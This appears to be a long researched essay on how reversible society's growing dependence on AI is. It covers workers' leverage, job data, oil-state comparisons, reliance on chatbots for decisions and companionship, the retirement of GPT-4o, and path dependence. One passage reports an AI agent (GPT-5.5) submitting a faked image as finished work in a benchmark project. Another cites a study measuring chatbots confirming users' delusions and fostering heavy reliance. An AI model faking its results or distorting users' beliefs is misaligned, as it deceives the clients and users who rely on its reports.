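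Part of the fallback would be to eat crops now fed to animals. In 2013 Emily Cassidy and colleagues calculated that people get only 59 of every 100 calories the world grows, because most of the calories in animal feed don't end up as food and some crops become fuel. A 35 per cent fall in harvests would leave 65 calories, which is enough if people ate all of them directly. A 48 per cent fall would leave 52, and people would have to grow more or eat less. These figures assume that the food reaches everyone, which would be very difficult without fuel for lorries and ships. Researchers such as David Denkenberger have proposed running vehicles on gas made from wood, and planting more land.

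The food supply could run without AI today, because fertiliser plants, refineries and tractors can. That could change if AI took over running these industries and the people who knew how to run them retired. Kulveit and colleagues describe another danger, in which AI keeps working but the economy stops maintaining the supply chains that people need, because serving AI systems is more profitable. Hand tools and stored grain would then help for a while, but people would also need enough land and influence to grow the next harvest.

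## If AI does most of the work, can workers regain their leverage?

People have leverage over an employer or a government that needs their work, because they can refuse to do it. If AI took over most work, governments could replace people's wages with public payments, but people living on those payments would have no work to withhold. Workers would regain leverage if employers needed them again. A few firms have rehired workers after expecting too much of AI, but rehiring would be much harder after years in which workers had lost their skills and firms had trained no replacements.

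### Wages, strikes, taxes and armies

Suppose a bookkeeper does work worth £50,000 a year to her employer, who can't easily replace her. She can push for a wage close to £50,000. If an AI system can do the same work for £10,000, the employer has no reason to pay her more than £10,000. She may do better if the AI takes over only part of her job and lets her serve more clients, which is one reason wages have risen despite centuries of automation.

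Strikes work when the employer can't carry on without the strikers. In October 2024 about 45,000 dockworkers closed ports on the American East and Gulf coasts for three days. They won a 62 per cent pay rise over six years, and later a contract that limits automation in the ports. When American air traffic controllers went on strike in 1981, President Ronald Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 of them. Staffing took about ten years to return to normal, but the government could hold out because supervisors, military controllers and colleagues who had stayed at work kept enough aircraft flying. Employers with capable AI could often use it to keep operating during a strike in the same way.

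The American federal government gets more than four fifths of its revenue from personal income and payroll taxes, mostly on wages, so it loses money when people are out of work. Kulveit and colleagues worry that it could come to rely on taxes from AI companies instead, in which case unemployment would hardly reduce its revenue.

Military service has also given people leverage. The political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage found that countries that raised mass armies for the world wars increased taxes on the rich far more than countries that didn't. They argue that once a state had conscripted ordinary people, it was hard to defend sparing the rich from higher taxes. Armies have since become smaller and more technical, so people were losing this leverage long before AI. Combat drones could reduce it further.

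People can have an income without the bargaining power to protect it, as in Alaska. Since 1982 the state has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker cut the dividend roughly in half, to $1,022, because the state was short of money. Residents couldn't strike over it. A state senator sued, but Alaska's supreme court ruled that politicians could decide the amount each year. In 2018 voters elected a governor who had promised full dividends, but the legislature kept paying less than the old formula would have given. Voting gave residents some influence, though less than a union has when its members can close the ports.

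Public payments can strengthen workers' bargaining position as long as employers still need their labour. Someone who receives £1,000 a month from the state can stay on strike longer than someone who relies on wages alone. A basic income could therefore help workers bargain over how firms use AI, but if it came after AI had replaced them, it would only help them meet their living costs.

### How much of the work AI can do

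AI cannot yet do most people's jobs from start to finish, but it is improving very quickly. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 240 freelance projects, including product designs, animations and data analyses. Half had taken a professional more than 11.5 hours. The agents got the same instructions and files as the professionals, and human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the result as at least equal to the professional's work. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, succeeds on 41.3 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, about twice as many as Claude Opus 5.5 or OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

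Freelancers can lose leverage even if the AI still fails at most projects, because clients could try it first and hire a person only when it failed. If the AI completed 41 of 100 projects, the 100 freelancers who once shared them would compete for the remaining 59, and some would cut their prices. But clients might commission more work if it were cheaper. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance platform Upwork, found larger budgets and more hours for projects related to AI, although both companies profit from such projects.

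Clients also need someone who can tell whether the AI has succeeded. *AI打工大排行* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that GPT-5.5 submitted a faked picture of a 3D model in one project, and that only a person who opened the model itself could detect the fake. The index leaves out physical work and projects that involve dealing with people, so a score of 41 per cent doesn't mean that AI could do 41 per cent of all jobs.

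The research organisation METR measures an AI's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the AI completes with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the horizon on mostly software tasks is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

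However, an employer couldn't just give AI a task that takes a programmer three days, because the AI would fail half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* adds that AI does substantially worse when people judge its work as a whole instead of running automatic checks. AI is also weaker at tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff asked models to design new tests of AI and found none of the designs useful. Still, the newest models had improved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year.

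Tests based on the regular work of staff at the research group Epoch AI had similar results. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave AI models tasks such as graphic design and planning research projects. The best models scored 65 per cent on average. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested newer models, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Most office workers therefore still have leverage in late 2026, because their employers need their judgement, but at the current pace of improvement they may not keep it for long.

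### Fewer jobs for beginners

AI may already be making it harder for young people to get a first job. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) studied the payroll records of 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month, up to June 2026. They grouped occupations into fifths by how many of their tasks language models could take over or speed up. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (89 instead of 110 for every 100 employed before).

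Experienced workers had no comparable shortfall, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6 per cent. Firms hired fewer young people into exposed jobs but didn't push more of them out. Employment of young people fell in occupations where people mostly have AI do tasks for them, but not in those where they mostly use it as an aid. Base pay changed little, so people who already had jobs had not visibly lost bargaining power, although the records leave out bonuses and shares.

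The decline may have other causes. Iscenko and Millet (2026) think the AI explanation is flawed and point to interest rates, which began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this and other explanations by comparing young people's employment in the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI, at firms with records going back to 2018.

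| What the comparison allows for | Relative decline in young people's employment |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 18 percentage points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 |
| Remote work | 15 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9 |
| All three | 8, which could be chance |

Interest rates make almost no difference here, and in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) the same economists call them a poor explanation for the decline in entry-level hiring. But their measure of sensitivity to interest rates comes from rate changes before 2020, which mostly affected industries that make goods, so it may miss effects on office work. Education matters much more. It could be either a separate cause, for instance if the pandemic left graduates less well prepared, or part of how AI affects employment, since language models are good at the kind of knowledge universities teach. The true effect of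 AI could therefore be close to 18 points or much smaller.

The pandemic also makes the trend harder to interpret, because the most exposed occupations did unusually well in 2020 and then fell back. But by late 2022 they had returned to their earlier position relative to other occupations, and they kept falling for more than three years after that, so a return to normal after the pandemic doesn't explain the later fall.

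The decline is much smaller in national data, which is the strongest reason for caution. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was 13.2 percentage points in the payroll sample but only 2.2 in a large government survey, where the true gap could have been zero. The payroll sample covers mostly larger firms, and only those that survived the whole period, so it would miss young people who joined start-ups. Many established firms have probably hired fewer beginners for exposed jobs, but it is much less certain that AI is the main reason.

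### When employers want people back

Some firms have already reversed job cuts they made because of AI. In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs because an AI voice system had reduced the number of calls. The workers' union said calls were rising and managers were helping to answer them. It took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal, and in August the bank apologised and let the staff keep their jobs. The reversal took only about a month because the workers were still available, knew the job and had a union.

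In early 2024 Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that too much attention to cost had lowered the quality of service, and that Klarna was recruiting people again. The new agents would work remotely and log in when needed, an arrangement Siemiatkowski compared to Uber. The AI continued to answer most customers. Klarna's experience shows that people can get work back without gaining much leverage, since an agent who refuses a shift is easy to replace.

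It is unclear how often this happens. In a 2025 survey by Orgvue, which sells workforce planning software, 39 per cent of business leaders said they had made people redundant because of AI, and more than half of those said they had made wrong decisions about the redundancies. But a firm may regret a redundancy without reversing it, which is much harder. These firms also regretted their decisions because the AI did worse than they had hoped, and fewer firms will have that reason to rehire as AI improves.

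Even if employers wanted people back, those who had lost their jobs might not recover fully. Economists use the term hysteresis for the lasting damage done by a temporary loss of jobs. Olivier Blanchard and Lawrence Summers popularised the idea in 1986 to explain why European unemployment had stayed high long after the shocks that raised it. Unemployed people may lose skills and contacts, and employers may take a long gap in a CV as a bad sign. In an experiment by Kory Kroft and colleagues, employers were less likely to reply to fictitious applicants who had been unemployed for longer.

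Losing a job or living through a recession can hurt workers for years. Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan found that long-serving workers in Pennsylvania who lost their jobs when their firms shrank still earned about 25 per cent less than expected some six years later. Danny Yagan found that Americans who had lived in areas hit especially hard by the 2007–09 recession were still less likely to have a job in 2015, even though unemployment there had recovered. Younger people may do better. Philip Oreopoulos and colleagues found that Canadians who graduated during a recession started on lower pay but typically caught up within about ten years.

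Workers as a group could regain leverage even if many of those who lost their jobs never did. If AI were withdrawn, the few people who could still do the work could demand high pay, while a 58-year-old former bookkeeper might find that nobody wanted to retrain her. The law would also matter, because scarcity helps workers only if they are free to leave. After the Black Death killed a third or more of England's people in the mid-fourteenth century, Parliament tried to hold wages down, but they rose anyway over the following decades. In much of eastern Europe, where workers were also scarce, landlords later bound peasants more tightly to the land.

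A lack of juniors would also make it harder to go back. If all firms stopped hiring beginners from 2026 to 2030, hardly anyone would have six to ten years' experience in 2036, and firms couldn't fill the gap by recruiting from each other. Textbooks wouldn't replace this experience, because senior people learned much of what they know through practice and have never fully written it down. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that experienced workers' employment grew faster in occupations that rely more on this tacit knowledge. So a firm may value its senior staff more while hiring fewer people who could succeed them.

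Each firm has an incentive to let others train junior workers, since a competitor can hire them away once they become useful. Some firms train people anyway. In February 2026 IBM announced that it would triple its entry-level hiring in the United States that year, including for jobs that people expected AI to do. Its head of human resources warned that cutting such hiring would leave companies short of experienced managers later.

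### Would AI make states behave like oil states?

If workers can't regain leverage through their jobs, they will depend more on governments to protect them. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) doubt that this protection would last. Like Kulveit and colleagues, they argue that states and companies will have little incentive to invest in people whose work they don't need. They compare this to oil-rich states that neglect their citizens. They expect AI to start displacing workers through "pyramid replacement", in which firms freeze entry-level hiring and then lay people off at higher and higher levels. The payroll data fit the hiring freeze, but there is no sign so far of layoffs moving upwards.

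The comparison rests on the theory that oil helps dictators stay in power. A ruler with oil money can keep taxes low and buy support, so people have less reason to demand a say. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries with more oil wealth tended to be less democratic. But countries differ in many other ways, and Saudi Arabia might have been a monarchy even without oil. Haber and Menaldo therefore studied how individual countries changed as their resource income rose or fell, using data from as far back as 1800 (*Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, 2011). They found no evidence that natural resources made countries less democratic.

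Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that the link between oil and democratization depended on the period. Between 1940 and 1980, dictatorships became democracies at almost the same rate whether or not they had much oil. After 1980, dictatorships without much oil became democracies at more than twice the rate of those that produced at least $100 worth per person a year. With a threshold of $500, the difference was fivefold.

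Andersen and Ross's explanation is that foreign companies took most of the profits from oil in developing countries until the 1970s, when governments seized the oil industry or forced the companies to accept worse terms. This gave rulers, for the first time, enough oil money to do without their citizens' support. Haber and Menaldo also pointed out that most of the 53 resource-rich countries they examined became more democratic over time. Andersen and Ross reply that the relevant comparison is with countries without much oil, which became democratic faster.

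Andersen and Ross have the better argument about recent decades, and their result holds whichever year from 1982 to 1990 is used to divide the data. But it covers only about a quarter of a century, and many major oil producers are neighbours with much else in common. In *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, Ross (2013) reviewed the wider research and concluded that oil makes authoritarian governments more durable. That is narrower than the claim Drago and Laine need for democratic countries. Norway was a well-established democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one while saving much of the oil revenue in a public fund.

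AI could weaken people's position more than oil does, because oil states still need workers and soldiers. In late 1978 Iran's oil workers went on strike against the Shah, and production fell from about 6 million barrels a day to about 1.5 million. They were a small part of the population, but the government depended on the oil they produced, and the strike helped bring the government down within months. A government that depended on AI profits would be less vulnerable to such a strike if AI also maintained the power stations and data centres.

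Norway's example supports the view that votes, property and law can protect people whom the economy no longer needs, as they already protect pensioners. But legal rights would protect people much less if AI replaced the officials, judges and police who uphold them.

Drago and Laine don't regard the curse as inevitable. They propose building AI that helps people do their work and that individual users control, making institutions more democratic, and protecting societies against AI catastrophes without concentrating power. People will find it easier to win such changes while others still need their work. A share in a company or a constitutional right has no expiry date, but the dockworkers' contract expires in 2030, when they will have to bargain over automation again with whatever leverage they still have.

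## Do people who hand decisions and companionship to AI take them back?

People who lose their jobs to AI seldom have a choice, but people freely choose to ask a chatbot whether to leave their partner, so that habit should be easier to reverse. In experiments, most participants managed without AI for days or weeks, but they seem to have gone back to it afterwards. No one knows how many of the heaviest users ever start deciding for themselves again.

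### What 1.5 million conversations contain

The best evidence on people who hand decisions to AI comes from *Who's in Charge?*, a January 2026 paper by two Anthropic researchers and two people who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. It measures "situational disempowerment", which is narrower than a whole society's loss of influence. People are situationally disempowered to the extent that they hold false beliefs about their situation, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values.

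An AI could disempower a woman who is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. It could convince her that the forest is only scrubland, pressure her into ranking jobs above wildlife against her own values, or write a public comment for her that misstates her view. Losing a skill is disempowering in this sense only if she needs it to see her situation clearly, judge it or act on her values. Someone who has GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars is not disempowered.

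A chat seldom reveals what a user truly values, so the researchers mostly measured whether a conversation had the potential to disempower someone. They took about 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's chatbot Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. A small Claude model filtered out irrelevant ones, such as requests for coding help, and a larger one rated the rest. On a test set, over 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a lenient standard on a scale with only four levels, since a "moderate" case could pass as "severe". Anthropic gives these approximate rates:

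| What the AI could distort | A severe case | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The AI confirms a user's delusion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | The user trusts only the AI's moral guidance | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user hands over decisions in many areas of life | 1 in 50 | 1 in 110 | 1 in 6,000 |

The potential for disempowerment was at least moderate in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software. Users generally asked for the responses they got. Some had Claude write every message to a romantic interest, and it told them how many hours to wait before sending each one.

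The researchers studied change over time using more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose, most sharply around June 2025. People may have become more willing to confide in AI, or different people may have started leaving ratings. Users may also have rated fewer ordinary conversations as Claude made fewer obvious mistakes, which would make personal conversations a larger share of the sample. A shift towards riskier topics can't fully explain the rise, because the rates also rose within those topics.

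Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. They were much less happy when they seemed to have acted on the AI's advice and regretted it. Some who had sent messages drafted by Claude told it afterwards "it wasn't me". But users who had apparently adopted false beliefs and acted on them still rated their conversations favourably. Regret gives users a reason to take decisions back, for instance by writing the next message themselves. They don't have that reason if they still believe something false that an AI convinced them of, such as that their family is spying on them.

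### What chat logs leave out

The researchers looked at each conversation separately, so they couldn't see whether a user later asked a friend, ignored the advice, or kept coming back with the same question. This method would also miss people who took their decisions back by giving up AI altogether, because they leave no further logs.

The rates are also per conversation, not per person. Severe reliance, in which users say they can't function without the AI, appeared in about 1 in 2,500 conversations. If a million people each had ten conversations in a week, about 4,000 of those conversations would show severe reliance. They could come from 4,000 people who each had one terrible day, most of whom might be fine by the following week, or from 400 people who showed severe reliance in all ten conversations and might find it very hard to stop.

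Other research suggests that people often act on AI advice. In 2025 Lennart Luettgau and colleagues had British adults spend 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with a chatbot. About three quarters of them later said they had followed its advice, but it brought no lasting improvement in their well-being.

### Companionship and loneliness

Many young people use AI for companionship. A Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries found that a third had an AI companion and 68 per cent had asked AI for advice (Gault, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, 2026). A survey by the Christian organisation Young Life in 11 countries also found that more than a third of young people had an AI companion. Most of those with one found it easier to confide in than some of their friends or relatives (Crossmap News, *Global study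 finds a third of young people have an AI companion*, 2026).

Few people who use AI companions have no other close friend. About 93 per cent of the people in the Gallup survey had at least one strong in-person friendship. Even if everyone without such a friendship had an AI companion, nearly four in five companion users would still have a close human friend.

Those who used AI as a friend did report more loneliness, but a survey that questions people once can't show whether the AI caused it. Loneliness may have led them to AI, or something else, such as moving to a new town, may have led to both. In a four-week trial with 981 people, Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues found that those who used a chatbot more ended up lonelier, but the participants had chosen how much to use it. Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that people felt less lonely after talking to an AI companion. Both effects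 could be real, since a companion may comfort people in the moment but also keep them from going out to meet others.

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence of cause because it reports a randomized experiment. The researchers paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, with about half assigned at random to stop for two weeks and the rest for one day. Loneliness fell by a tenth of a standard deviation more in the two-week group. This small change would move a typical person from the middle of the loneliness ranking to about the 46th percentile. The two-week group also saw more people in person, and some asked relatives or colleagues questions they would otherwise have put to AI. Their mood didn't measurably improve, and they worked about as many hours as before.

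These people mostly used ChatGPT for practical tasks, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen to someone who gave up an AI girlfriend. It does suggest that AI can crowd out human contact even when people aren't using it for company.

### Two weeks off, and then back

Most participants managed to stop using AI. Of those in the two-week group who finished the study, 81 per cent kept to the ban completely, as far as Zhao and colleagues could tell. But they recruited only people who were willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which left out those who would have found it hardest.

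Two weeks after the ban ended, the two-week group reported using AI considerably less than the other group did. Yet the ChatGPT records of the 326 participants who shared them showed no significant difference between the groups. The sample may have been too small to detect a modest decline. It is also quite possible that people returned to their old habits while believing they had changed. The two-week group still felt less lonely and more in control of their lives than the other group, so the break may have helped them even if they returned to ChatGPT.

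In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten heavy users in South Korea, most of them students, to go without language models for four working days. Participants felt the work they did was more their own. But they also put tasks off until the study was over, and some avoided asking people for help because they didn't want to be a "finger princess", Korean slang for someone who pesters others with questions she could easily look up. One student said she wouldn't have taken part if a coding assignment had been due, because she had never done one without ChatGPT and didn't much want to learn how.

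### When OpenAI retired GPT-4o

Sometimes the company ends the relationship by withdrawing the model. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o, which had been the default for 451 days. Users protested on X under the hashtag #keep4o, and one told OpenAI's chief executive that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Within days, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option for paying customers.

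*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) interprets the protest as grief over a lost attachment rather than a reasoned judgement that the new model was worse. That is only partly convincing. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the first nine days. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to GPT-4o, but 13 per cent were about depending on it for work, and some mentioned both. A designer who had spent months learning to get good results from one model had a practical reason to be angry. Many users also objected to having no say. However, the posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who coped well had little reason to post.

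OpenAI could reverse its decision quickly because it still had the model, while users could only complain. The access they regained was not quite the same, because from September ChatGPT could switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had picked. OpenAI announced on 29 January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o after all, and did so on 13 February. It said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model on a given day. That figure probably understates how many people wanted GPT-4o, because by then they had to pay for it, and 0.1 per cent could still be hundreds of thousands of people.

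This time the protest failed. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts up to the end of March. Only 2.3 per cent were mainly about alternatives, such as moving to another company's AI. In 28 per cent of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, users argued that nothing else was equivalent. These users wanted GPT-4o back and showed little interest in learning to live without an AI model.

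Nobody seems to have tracked how the users who protested GPT-4o's retirement fared. The number of posts gradually fell afterward, which could mean that people recovered, switched to another AI or gave up protesting. Some may be better off, since OpenAI associated GPT-4o with "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance". When the companion app Soulmate shut down in 2023, Jaime Banks found that some users mourned as if someone had died, while others tried to recreate their companion on another service. Moving to another service would leave them still dependent on AI for company.

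### When everyone else uses it

People find it harder to stop using AI when others assume that everyone uses it. Suppose an essay takes a student five hours alone and two hours with AI. If most of the class uses AI, the teacher may notice that students finish their essays easily and set two a week instead of one. Students with AI now spend four hours a week, and a student without it spends ten. She can still refuse AI, but refusing now takes her six extra hours a week instead of three.

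Several of the Koreans in the study by Oh and colleagues felt this pressure. One used to consider using language models cheating, but now believed that people who didn't use them were only hurting themselves. Another had a professor who told him to use one to get paperwork over with. Some employers now require workers to use AI. In April 2025 the chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify told staff that using AI was now a basic expectation and would count in their performance reviews. Public services can leave people even less choice. When the US Social Security Administration put an AI agent on its national phone line, callers had to deal with AI whether or not they wanted to.

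Such pressure may keep people using something they would prefer nobody had. In 2023 Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked American college students about giving up TikTok for four weeks. On average, the students wanted $59 to give it up alone, but would have paid $28 to have everyone at their college, themselves included, do so. Students may be less keen for everyone to give up AI, because it saves them work as well as helping them keep up with their friends. Still, the study shows why someone who can't bring herself to stop alone might vote for a ban.

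### Schools that try to stop together

New York City's schools blocked ChatGPT on school devices and networks in January 2023 and lifted the restriction four months later, when the chancellor attributed it to a knee-jerk fear. Education Week reported that New York and Los Angeles, the two largest school districts in the United States, announced new restrictions in September 2026. New York banned students' use of generative AI in elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students.

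A school district can ban AI in class for every pupil, which a single family can't do. A child who works without it is then no longer at a disadvantage there, and teachers can set work that suits someone working alone. This could help pupils learn, since students in the Turkish high school trial who had practised with an ordinary chatbot did worse without it. But a district has little control over what children do on their phones at home, so if homework still counts towards grades, much of the pressure to use AI will remain.

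It is too early to know whether the restrictions work. Test scores alone wouldn't show whether pupils rely less on AI, since they might learn more in class and still ask a chatbot about everything else. A better test would be whether they use AI less in the evenings and at weekends, and whether that lasts once they reach a school that allows it. For New York's youngest pupils, the ban would mostly prevent dependence rather than reverse it, because many of them don't yet rely on AI.

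## When does an early choice become impossible to undo?

Early choices about AI can become hard to undo because people build later choices on them. A hospital that buys software to read its scans may then hire fewer radiologists, plan its next scanning department around the software, and promise patients faster results. To give up the software, it would have to change all of these too. Economists call this path dependence. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, described a path-dependent process as one whose outcome can depend heavily on events in the distant past, including accidents. Path dependence rarely makes it impossible to go back, but it can make going back so expensive that nobody tries.

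### How a few early users can decide for everyone

The economist W. Brian Arthur developed the best-known model of path dependence. His paper *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) describes two new technologies, A and B, that compete to replace an old one. People arrive one at a time in random order, and each picks a technology and keeps it. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but each technology also becomes more attractive as more people adopt it, for instance because its makers learn from experience.

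Suppose that people get 10 points from the technology they prefer and 8 from the other, plus one point for every earlier user.

| Person | Prefers | Value of A | Value of B | Chooses | Users of A and B afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 10 | 8 | A | 1 and 0 |
| 2 | B | 9 | 10 | B | 1 and 1 |
| 3 | A | 11 | 9 | A | 2 and 1 |
| 4 | A | 12 | 9 | A | 3 and 1 |
| 5 | A | 13 | 9 | A | 4 and 1 |
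| 6 | B | 12 | 11 | A | 5 and 1 |

The sixth person prefers B but gets more out of A, because A has a lead of three users. From then on everyone chooses A, so its lead keeps growing. If the third, fourth and fifth people had preferred B, B would have won. With these numbers, one technology gets a decisive lead after nine people on average. Even someone who knew how many people preferred each technology couldn't have predicted the winner without knowing the order in which they arrived.

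At first, a small subsidy can reverse the outcome. After the sixth person has chosen, a subsidy of just over 2 points would persuade the next person who prefers B to choose it. After another 20 people have chosen A, it would take more than 22 points. Arthur concluded that once a market has tipped, small subsidies achieve nothing, and one large enough to work may drive out the dominant technology instead of restoring a balance.

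Some technologies become less attractive as they spread. Hydroelectric power gets more expensive once the best dam sites are taken, so other sources of electricity can compete. AI could face a similar limit if data centres push up the price of electricity, but so far it has mostly become better and cheaper for its users.

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) showed that a market can also settle on the worse technology. In one example, technology A is worth 10 to its first user and gains one point with every ten users, while technology B starts at 4 and gains three. After 90 users, B would be worth 31 and A only 19. But the first user chooses A because it is worth more at the start, and everyone after that does the same, so no one ever adopts B.

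The economists Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, objected that anyone who owned B would have good reason to pay early users to choose it. If the values rise in steps of ten users, the owner could pay the first ten people a little over 6 points each and the next ten a little over 3. This would cost slightly more than 90 points in total. B would then catch up with A and soon overtake it, and the owner could recover the money by charging later users more.

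This is a good answer for products that somebody owns. AI companies can sell their services at a loss for years in the hope of profits later. But nobody owns the ability to do the work without AI, and employers hesitate to train people whom a competitor can hire away. David noticed the same problem with typists. Governments can pay for training, as many already do for doctors, but the market remedy is likely to help AI more than it helps human work.

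### The keyboard dispute

David's own example was the QWERTY keyboard. In the 1860s and 1870s the inventor Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys of an early typewriter so that its type bars would jam less often. Other designs soon solved the jamming too, and by 1880 Americans had bought only about 5,000 QWERTY machines. Then touch typing appeared, and its teachers used QWERTY. Offices bought the machines that trained typists could use, and typists learned the layout they expected to find in offices. By the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY, because manufacturers could change their keyboards cheaply while typists couldn't easily change their habits.

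David believed the industry had chosen the wrong layout. He cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which retraining typists on the rival Dvorak layout paid for itself within ten days. *The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was worse. The economic historian Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, agrees that the experiments were dubious and that switching wouldn't be worth the cost. But he points out that Liebowitz and Margolis never addressed David's explanation that QWERTY won because typing teachers had adopted it. Estimates of Dvorak's efficiency advantage range from about 2 to 10 per cent. The keyboard is therefore fairly good evidence that an accident of timing can settle a standard for more than a century, but it gives little reason to think that such accidents do great harm.

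Today anyone can change their keyboard layout for free in a computer's settings, but hardly anyone does. Switching no longer requires new equipment, but people would still have to relearn how to type. Similarly, a firm that gives up AI may be able to remove the software in an afternoon, but its staff may need years to relearn the work.

### Which mistakes could people have avoided?

Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish three degrees of path dependence, which differ in whether people could have done better.

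In first-degree path dependence, an early choice lasts but does no harm. A hospital might pick one of two equally good AI scribes and keep it because switching would be a nuisance. In second-degree path dependence, people come to regret a choice that was sensible given what they knew. A hospital might let its nurses stop calculating drug doses because the best studies say they could relearn the skill in a week, then find that relearning takes a year. In third-degree path dependence, people knew of a better option and could have taken it, but didn't. The same hospital would be an example if it had known that relearning would take a year and could have kept its nurses in practice with a cheap monthly exercise, but chose not to.

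Only the third degree of path dependence is an avoidable error. Liebowitz and Margolis think it is rare, because people who can see a large avoidable loss can usually profit by preventing it.

Puffert's strongest counterexample is the small coal wagons that British railways used until the mid-twentieth century. Research by Scott suggests that replacing them with larger, modern wagons would have cut operating costs by about 56 per cent. But the collieries owned many of the wagons, and the law required the railways to carry them or pay compensation. The railways would also have saved little until most of the old wagons were gone. The wagons disappeared only after the government nationalised both the railways and the coal industry.

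Liebowitz and Margolis could reply that changing the law earlier might have cost more than it was worth, in which case nobody made an avoidable error. But if every political obstacle counts as a cost, this defence could excuse almost any lasting loss. Their test also measures total wealth and ignores who gains and who loses. If AI made a country richer while most of its people lost their influence, the change could pass the test. A mistake can also be just as hard to undo when nobody could have foreseen it.

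### What holds a choice in place

The simplest obstacle to change is sunk investment. Suppose a firm owns a machine that costs £30,000 a year to run. A better machine would cost £20,000 a year to run, plus £15,000 a year to pay off. The firm sensibly keeps the old machine because it is already paid for. This obstacle disappears when the machine wears out.

Yet some choices outlast all the original equipment. More than half of the world's railways have rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart, because the engineer George Stephenson was used to that width from coal tramways near Newcastle. The width has survived the early rails and wagons because railways replace their track and trains gradually, and anything new has to fit what is already in use. A company that replaces its software piece by piece has a similar problem, because every new piece has to work with the AI systems already there.

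Learning also favours whatever people already use. Puffert cites Robin Cowan's research on nuclear power. The dominant reactor design came from submarines, and governments rushed it into use during the Cold War. Engineers then gained so much experience with it that it remained the sensible choice for new power stations, even though other designs might have become better with the same effort. The difference between AI and human ability can grow in a similar way, because developers keep improving the AI while people get worse at the work they no longer do.

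Network effects arise when the value of a choice depends on what others choose. Some farmers control pests with insects that eat them, but pesticide drifting from neighbouring fields can kill the helpful insects. A farmer who wants to stop spraying may therefore have to persuade all the neighbours to stop too. Students face much the same problem when all their classmates use AI.

Institutions also adapt to a technology and then outlast the reasons for adopting it. David (1994), in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, likened the codes and channels organisations use for information to long-lasting equipment. He also stressed that people coordinate through shared expectations based on past experience. If courts came to expect lawyers to review 10,000 documents in a week, a lawyer without AI would miss the deadline however competent she was. Going back would require new court rules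 as well as more lawyers.

Finally, some people profit from the existing system and will defend it. *Carbon Lock-In* (Seto, Davis and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of people who own pipelines and petrol stations. They have a strong interest in others burning oil because their property has little other use. Owners of data centres built for AI would have a similar interest in others using AI.

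### Cars, coal and several obstacles at once

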